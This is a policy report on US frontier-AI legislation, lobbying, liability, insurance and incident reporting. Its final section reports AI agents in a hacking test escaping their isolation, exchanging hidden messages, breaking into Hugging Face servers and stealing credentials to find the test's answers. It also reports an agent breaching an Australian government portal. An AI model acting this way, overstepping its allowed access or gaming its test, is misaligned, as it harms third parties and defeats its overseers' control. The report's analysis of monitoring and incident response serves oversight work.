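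In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined safety duties for developers with a three-year freeze on state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

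Industry wants a single standard for AI. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a December panel that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) gives the association's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. However, few of these laws concern catastrophic risk, and the frontier laws don't apply to small businesses. On frontier safety, Congress would mainly be unifying three similar laws, in California, New York and Illinois.

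### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law based on those three. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states try out the rules, Congress adopts them nationally, and federal law then overrides state laws on the same risks. Developers would have to evaluate severe risks, publish frameworks, hire annual auditors, secure unreleased model weights, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability.

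The blueprint would eventually require the most capable models to be tested before release by the federal centre, which it still calls CAISI. The centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a model's release. If it missed a legal deadline for any reason, including lack of staff, the developer could release the model anyway. That could happen often with the centre's present budget. A company that wanted less testing would then benefit from keeping the centre small, although OpenAI asks Congress to fund it properly and give it permanent legal status.

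OpenAI also wants the centre to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and says this could become the decade's most consequential safety issue. OpenAI's position on this danger is stronger than the one in the final European Code.

OpenAI's request has changed considerably since 2025, when it asked for relief from 781 proposed state bills in exchange for voluntarily sharing data with the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*. By September 2026, the company was asking Congress for mandatory rules and promising to support state bills until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It backed four California bills that week. It still wants a single national standard for frontier safety.

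### What Congress has done

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its duties increase with a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). All frontier developers would publish reports on new models. Large ones, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, would also publish a framework, follow it and undergo annual audits. Those that have spent at least $10 billion would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation.

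The bill is tougher than OpenAI's blueprint because it would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days and a final order 90, renewable only on new findings. The department would have to state its reasons and defend them at a hearing, and the developer could go to court. No other federal body could restrict a model on those grounds. The government stopped Claude Fable 5 with an export-control letter that gave no details, and the bill's process would be a clear improvement on that.

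| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the details** | Independent experts with about 1,000 participants, then each developer | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer, above federal minimum requirements |
| **Power to halt a model** | Yes | No | No | Yes, for an imminent catastrophe |
| **Maximum fine** | €15 million or 3% of global turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an order to halt |

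The July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

That changed after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary under which stricter state laws would stand. Courts might still have to decide whether a state law was "more protective" if, for example, it required faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

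Congress has not passed any version. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What outsiders can change

The FRONTIER Act gives nonprofits some grounds for optimism. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, criticised the June draft for overriding too many state laws. The sponsors then limited the override to laws on catastrophic risk, which left states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Rep. Lori Trahan's office credits the group's feedback, and the group now supports the bill. The text did change in the direction Public Knowledge wanted, although the office has reasons to flatter a new ally.

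Workers can reveal whether a company follows its own framework. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the July version of the FRONTIER Act for offering no channel for whistleblowers in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*. Employees have less influence over the laws. In 2024 more than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it.

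The public influences AI policy mostly through elections. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Trahan announced her new approach to pre-emption 16 days after the vote. Elections can give legislators a reason to act on AI, but they don't settle technical details such as how long a test should last or how to secure a model's weights.

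Ordinary people have a claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act would count mitigation as acceptable if it made a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would leave that assessment to a private verification organisation. Optimistic assumptions about benefits can justify enormous risks, as the earlier break-even calculations showed. The definition would also let a developer omit a cheap safeguard if the model's benefits were large enough. Congress could avoid leaving the choice to a private organisation by setting a maximum risk itself, or by requiring developers to adopt every safeguard whose benefits exceed its cost.

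### Unequal money and expertise

Being consulted is of little use to a group that cannot afford the staff to respond. Participants in the European process had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The second draft was published six days before Christmas, with comments due in mid-January. These deadlines favour large developers, which can pay staff to do this work full-time.

Developers also got more of the drafters' time. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that developers had separate workshops with the working groups' leaders. Most other participants joined large online meetings where they had little chance to speak. The drafters needed to question developers closely about how they work, but the drafters could have published the answers and let others respond.

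The same two groups estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spends €151 million a year lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. In the United States, Meta reported spending more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI reported $1.76 million. These totals cover every issue the companies lobby on, so they do not show how much went towards weakening safety rules.

Election spending is easier to connect to particular laws. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Safety campaigners may welcome that money, but money tied to two rival developers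 now helps fund both sides of the debate over how to regulate them.

### Whether lobbying weakened the drafts

Drafters sometimes remove a requirement for good reasons, so a weakened draft doesn't prove regulatory capture, in which a rule comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. A company's private request followed by a matching change in the text would be better evidence.

In 2022, OpenAI urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high-risk", according to documents that Time magazine obtained and reported on in 2023. The draft AI Act that Parliament approved did not contain the wording OpenAI had opposed. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing, so OpenAI's own influence is uncertain. The final Act imposed new duties on general-purpose models anyway.

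Research on other industries suggests that business influence on rules is common. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied 40 American federal rules and the comments on them. Businesses sent more than half of the comments, and agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted. Some of the businesses' comments may have contained better information, but businesses can also afford to produce more of it.

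For AI, the evidence is mostly expert opinion. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 17 AI policy specialists. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten were concerned about industry influence over academics. Influence over the agenda may be the hardest to detect, because comparing drafts of a rule cannot reveal a requirement that nobody proposed.

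### What only developers know

Developers reply that outsiders write rules nobody can follow. For example, a draft might require a six-week test before every new version of a model. If a developer updates its models weekly, often to fix safety faults, the rule would leave users with the faulty version for longer. Outsiders may not realise this, but the developer can point it out and may be able to suggest which updates are large enough to need a new test.

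Developers know what is feasible, which is a good reason to consult them. But they also gain from exaggerating the difficulty of complying, so they should not make the decisions. Drafters can ask a developer for data, consult former employees and independent evaluators, and let rivals' engineers challenge its claims, as they can in California's working groups under SB 813.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, policymakers, industry and technical experts would refine the details of federal oversight. The blueprint doesn't mention consumer groups, unions or the public at that stage, even though the details determine what the duties mean in practice.

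### Independent chairs, disclosure and funding

Independent chairs, which the European Code already had, keep developers from writing the final text. The chairs still depend on what participants tell them, so they need time and staff to check those claims.

Disclosure makes influence easier to trace. A drafting body could publish every comment and a record of every meeting, and explain each important change, including who asked for it and what evidence they gave. Companies could redact genuine trade secrets and security details. With this disclosure, critics of the European Code would have known why assessing the risk of discrimination became optional.

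Funding would help groups that cannot afford to take part. American law already lets a federal agency pay members of a rule-drafting committee if they lack the money to attend and the committee needs them for balance. The EU also funds organisations that represent consumers and workers in technical standard-setting. Twenty full-time specialists at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, less than half the US testing centre's budget. The government should not choose recipients because they agree with it, so an independent panel could award the money for several years at a time.

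## Liability and insurance

Most guardrails require someone to foresee a danger and write a rule against it. Liability instead makes whoever caused an injury pay for it afterward. A developer that expects to pay has a financial reason to prevent harm, even harm that no legislator has thought of. But this works only for harms the developer can afford, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any AI company owns. Insurance is the usual way to cover losses that large, but insurers have so far shown little interest in covering AI catastrophes.

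### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law governs claims for compensation. It affects a developer's choices through expected damages, which are the amount the developer might have to pay multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and another month of testing would halve that chance. The testing cuts expected damages by $10 million, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that.

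Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and would treat frontier AI the same way. Weil wants liability to be the main way of governing AI.

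In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, which he says is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Manufacturers face some strict liability for defective products, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. His main worry about strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while collecting only part of the benefit. A developer that had to pay for every overdose might stop its model from answering questions about safe doses of common medicines.

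Weil objects that negligence law fails when nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has said the same about drug companies selling a medicine too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan seems right about the law, but a jury would still have to find the whole release unreasonable, which is much harder to prove than a missing filter.

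### What the courts have decided

In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had used the company's chatbot. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it and four related cases, so no jury decided whether they were at fault. Ramakrishnan lists about a dozen early suits over harm by AI models and reports no other outcomes.

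The suits against OpenAI involve a frontier developer more directly. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT had planned how she would come off her medication over about 25 days. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents argue that OpenAI already forbids its models to reproduce copyrighted text, whatever the user asks, and could have set an equally firm limit on prescription advice. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says Wan used a model it has since withdrawn. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against the company that month.

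These cases could reveal how developers make safety decisions, because plaintiffs who allege negligence have to investigate what the company knew and did. But the prospect of a lawsuit also discourages companies from looking for risks. If a developer tests its model, learns that it encourages suicide and releases it anyway, the test results can become evidence for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. A developer that never ran the test leaves less evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate the risks.

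A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### Harms larger than the company

Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is only $50 million a year, a twentieth of the expected harm.

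A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would spare the public $500 million a year in expected harm. It would save the company only $25 million in expected damages, so a company that looked only at those damages would not buy it. Weil adds in his Noema essay that a company has no financial reason to care if the harm grows larger once an award would bankrupt it.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability here, because a careful company may owe nothing. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures. One adds expected damages to the cost of the programme, and the other adds expected harm.

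| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total under strict liability | Total including all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| **Advanced** | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| **Comprehensive** | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for everyone overall. If a court would excuse a developer that had adopted the advanced programme, the developer would upgrade, because it would pay $50 million and owe nothing, compared with $60 million under the basic programme. But if the court insisted on the comprehensive programme, the developer would return to the basic one and risk liability, because $60 million is less than the $200 million the comprehensive programme would cost. A negligence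 rule improves the incentive to take care, but it cannot make a company spend more on care than it stands to lose.

The numbers don't account for how much executives may care about their reputations and, in the worst disasters, their lives. They also don't account for the value of a leading developer's business, which may far exceed that of its cash and computers but would presumably collapse after a disaster.

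### Punitive damages for near misses

A company might be unable to pay for the harm from a catastrophe, so a court could make it pay damages before one happens. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages for smaller incidents that reveal a risk of uninsurable harm.

In the trillion-dollar example, $950 million of expected harm a year goes unpaid. Suppose the company also has a 10% chance each year of a related accident that does $100 million of damage. If a court charged the company an extra $9.5 billion for each such accident, the company would expect to pay the missing $950 million a year, and the safeguard would be well worth buying. But if the yearly chance of the smaller accident were only 1%, the extra charge would have to be $95 billion, and the company would again be unable to pay it. Weil concedes that his framework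 wouldn't work well if near misses were rare.

Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A court might then award large punitive damages when a model attacks a company's network during a test, because better containment would reduce both risks, but it might award none for a chatbot's bad medical advice.

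Courts would have to quantify these risks, and nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe with any confidence. American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require reckless or malicious conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $9.5 billion charge is 95 times the damage. A legislature could relax the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit.

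### Insurers as judges of risk

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. If the company in the example had to carry $500 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $500 million a year. The safeguard that halves the risk would cost $200 million and save the company $250 million in premiums, so the company would buy it, provided the insurer could tell that the risk had fallen.

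The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) thinks insurers would judge AI risks better than the private certifiers that several bills would license. Developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, who would then have the same conflict of interest as other auditors. Insurers also depend on their clients for income, but they lose their own capital if they underestimate a risk. The institute adds in a blog post that insurers gain directly from making clients safer. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that monitor how people drive.

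One precedent for using insurance to make AI safer is the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist. Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

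Houses in Philadelphia burned often enough for an insurer to learn which ones were dangerous. AI catastrophes would be too rare to reveal that an insurer was underpricing them or that a private regulator was lax, and the insurer's managers could collect bonuses for years before a claim. An insurer's capital is also limited. One with $10 billion would lose all of it whether the harm was $100 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no more financial reason than a developer to worry about the difference.

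Insurers also can't see which models their clients run or whether the controls their clients claim actually exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such claims. LawAI's argument is therefore most convincing for frequent, affordable losses, such as mistakes by AI agents that handle payments. For catastrophes, an insurer has a better motive than a certifier chosen by the developer, but it would still need independent testers to tell it what it was insuring.

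A legislature that made insurance compulsory would also have to decide what happens when no insurer will provide the required cover. Forcing the developer to shut down would let insurers block frontier AI development, but granting an exemption would excuse the companies that insurers consider riskiest.

### What insurers sell and exclude

This is already a practical problem. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, a large company that insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would pay for billions of dollars of liability cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in selling such cover, but the developers tell investors much the same about its availability.

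Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

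Small policies can still be useful if the insurer tests the model before it sells coverage. In the trillion-dollar example, though, a $50 million policy has an expected catastrophe payout of only $50,000 a year, and no insurer would pay for months of expert testing to avoid so small an expected loss.

Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes the broadest standard exclusion, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI, and narrower ones that remove only some of these. The filings don't show how many customers have an exclusion, but a shop that uses a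 chatbot can no longer assume that its existing policy covers bad advice the chatbot gives a customer.

AI-specific policies have gaps too. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read strictly, that could exclude every frontier model. A few larger arrangements exist, such as the cover Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer through Google Cloud, but Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* calls these exceptions.

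### Pools, bonds and a government backstop

AI developers could insure one another through a mutual pool, as Philadelphia's householders did. The developers understand the technology better than an outside insurer and would have a reason to report a reckless member. But if six developers each pledged all of their $50 billion in assets, the pool would hold $300 billion, less than a third of the loss in the example. Competition law could also make it risky for developers to share the information the pool would need.

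Investors could supply more capital through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators might require them. Investors put money into a separate fund and collect regular payments from the developer. If a defined AI disaster occurs, they lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage. Because the money is set aside from the start, it is available even if the developer goes bankrupt. Someone would still have to define the disaster in advance and persuade investors to bet on its probability.

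Only a government can pay for losses above some level. If it promises to cover them for free, developers have even less reason to be careful. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge each large developer a fee based on its risk, with no private insurer in between. This would restore some of the incentive to be careful, although officials would face the same shortage of data as insurers. Trout acknowledges that a government can't pay for human extinction either.

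### How nuclear operators share a disaster

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American nuclear reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. Congress added this shared pool in 1975. The insurance and the pool together provide up to $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A surcharge of up to 5% on the owners' contributions can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.

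The American nuclear industry owes nothing beyond its insurance pool. Congress has committed to consider further relief, but not to provide any particular amount. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says this limit on liability helped attract private investment. The limit is also a subsidy, because the public bears the risk of any damage above it. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including cleanup and decommissioning, at more than ¥20 trillion, very roughly ten times the American pool.

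The private layer is cheap. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. No accident has ever drawn on the shared layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

Price-Anderson's most useful idea for AI is that all reactor operators share the cost of a major accident, which gives each of them a reason to care about the worst-run plant. But a loss is easier to spread across 95 reactors than across five to eight frontier developers. To match the $15 billion that reactor operators collectively pledge, six developers would have to pledge $2.5 billion each, which the largest could manage. A $1 trillion fund would require $167 billion from each. The flat contribution is also a poor model, because a careful operator owes as much per reactor as a careless one. An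 AI version should charge more to developers with weaker safeguards.

Nuclear operators also need a federal licence and face inspectors who can shut a plant down. Congress limited their liability but did not rely on liability to keep reactors safe. Giving AI companies a similar cap without similar supervision would copy only the part of this arrangement that benefits the industry.

### When a user does the harm

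In many of the scenarios people worry about, a customer misuses the model. Ball accepts that a developer should pay if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people. But he would protect certified developers from claims over misuse, as an early version of California's SB 813 would have done. He argues that AI will underlie most economic activity, as electricity does. A power company can be liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a criminal uses its electricity to run a computer. He doubts that courts could say which misuses a developer should have foreseen, since intelligence is involved in everything people do.

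Ball also distrusts the courts as regulators. Juries with no expertise would set the first standards for frontier AI, in whatever order cases came to trial. Plaintiffs would sue the richest company in the chain, which is not necessarily the most culpable. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup and built partly on Anthropic's model. If Manus injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target. Only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

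A liability shield removes a developer's incentive to take care. Suppose a $5 million monitoring system would prevent $20 million of expected fraud by a model's users. A developer that had to pay for the fraud would buy the system, while a protected one would save $5 million and leave the victims with the loss. Ball would replace this incentive with a private regulator's rules, so the success of his plan depends on the quality of those rules.

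The comparison with electricity is also weaker than it looks, because an AI developer can often detect and refuse a dangerous request, while a power company can't tell what its customers are doing. Ball himself notes that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, which frontier AI is not.

Negligence law already avoids the most absurd results. Ramakrishnan imagines a student who learns to program well from an AI model and later uses the skill to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Strict liability would make the developer pay, but under negligence a judge could dismiss the claim before it reached a jury. The claim would be stronger if the developer had ignored clear signs that the student was planning a theft.

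Ball's complaint about juries is harder to dismiss, because a single badly reasoned verdict could change how every developer behaves. But immunity is an excessive remedy. Legislators could instead tell courts to treat compliance with a demanding public standard as strong evidence of care, and still let victims show that the developer knew the standard wasn't enough.

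## Reporting incidents and responding to them

Courts, insurers and regulators can't act on an AI incident until somebody notices it and tells them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into computers at Hugging Face and at an Australian government agency. OpenAI took days to notice one break-in and weeks to notice the other. California and the European Union already require developers to report some incidents, and New York will from January 2027. But these laws don't require the developer to warn the victim, and neither break-in clearly met California's or New York's definition of a reportable incident.

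### From detection to response

The first person to notice an incident may be the victim, an outside researcher or an engineer alerted by monitoring software. That person has to reach someone with authority to stop the model. The developer should then tell the victim, who may have a security flaw to fix, and any regulator it is legally required to notify. Someone, preferably not a person who caused the incident, also has to find out what happened and warn other companies that might have the same fault.

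Damage can continue until someone stops the model or fixes the vulnerability, so delays at each stage add up. If a developer takes two months to look at its records, a regulator can't recover that time by answering within an hour.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then attacked Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

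| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| **27 June** | An alert leads on-call staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| **5 July** | After an outage, OpenAI's security team starts repairing the affected system, and testing later resumes |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face |
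| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| **19 July** | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| **20 July** | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| **21 July** | OpenAI makes its role public |
| **26 August** | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI had the first warning more than six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant and treated the outage as an ordinary security fault. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and within days the agents had built another. Two weeks before the break-in, the alert of 27 June reached people who could have stopped the test, but they decided they didn't need to. The staff needed a rule about when to stop, because better monitoring would not have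 changed that decision.

The delay from 16 to 20 July had a different cause. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on the day of the disclosure. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials its own investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its agents were the attacker. Victims can publish traces of an attack, but there is no routine for every developer to check its own records for a match.

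According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open-weight Chinese model instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fewer restrictions, but a company needs to get that approval before an attack.

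### Who investigates

OpenAI wrote a 37-page report on the incident and asked two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the nonprofits' 91-page study to events between 7 and 13 July. This left out the missed warnings in May and June and the week after 13 July, when the agents broke further into OpenAI's own network. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the federal National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate. Nobody has that job for AI, although state attorneys general can demand documents, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

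OpenAI's own investigation was still useful. It found that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents kept trying riskier methods instead of giving up. Stronger barriers around the test would not address that, so OpenAI is now also training models to stop when a task looks impossible.

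OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

### Ninety-seven days to disclose the Medicare breach

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released in November.

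OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It told no one in Australia for another 29 days, until it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. The public found out on 24 September, 97 days after the breach.

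The 54 days show how hard it is to find an incident when nobody is watching as it happens, and the agency had noticed nothing. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents with misbehaving agents, and the company was using about 7,000 specialised chips to search for more incidents.

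Kwon said OpenAI took 29 days because it wanted to understand the facts first. He now thinks it is better to warn people while the information is still partial. That seems right, because the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same flaw, and its owner could have closed it without knowing why the agent had gone there.

Australia's government was also slow. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised only the company's delay in notifying the government, though he said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. Services Australia handled the email as a report of a routine software flaw. That was reasonable for the portal, but the news that an AI agent had broken into a government system by itself mattered to other agencies too, and it took nine days to reach them. On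 18 September, Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans a bill in 2027 and a regulator that can impose heavy penalties, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to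 report such incidents.

### Who can order a stop

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the alert at OpenAI came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.

Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted for its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had applied this rule to the July alert, the agents would have stopped about two hours before they reached the secrets. The company is also clarifying who can end a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, and building tools to shut tests down if nobody answers an alert. Such a rule will sometimes interrupt an expensive run because of a false alert. But a run can usually resume, and a rule written in advance means a junior engineer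 doesn't have to defend the decision in the middle of the night.

No government could have acted within those hours. Public powers to halt a model, such as the European Commission's, matter more when a company refuses to stop or when customers already have the model.

### What developers must report

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Closely modelled on California's | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches; disruption of critical infrastructure |
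| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **Recipient** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

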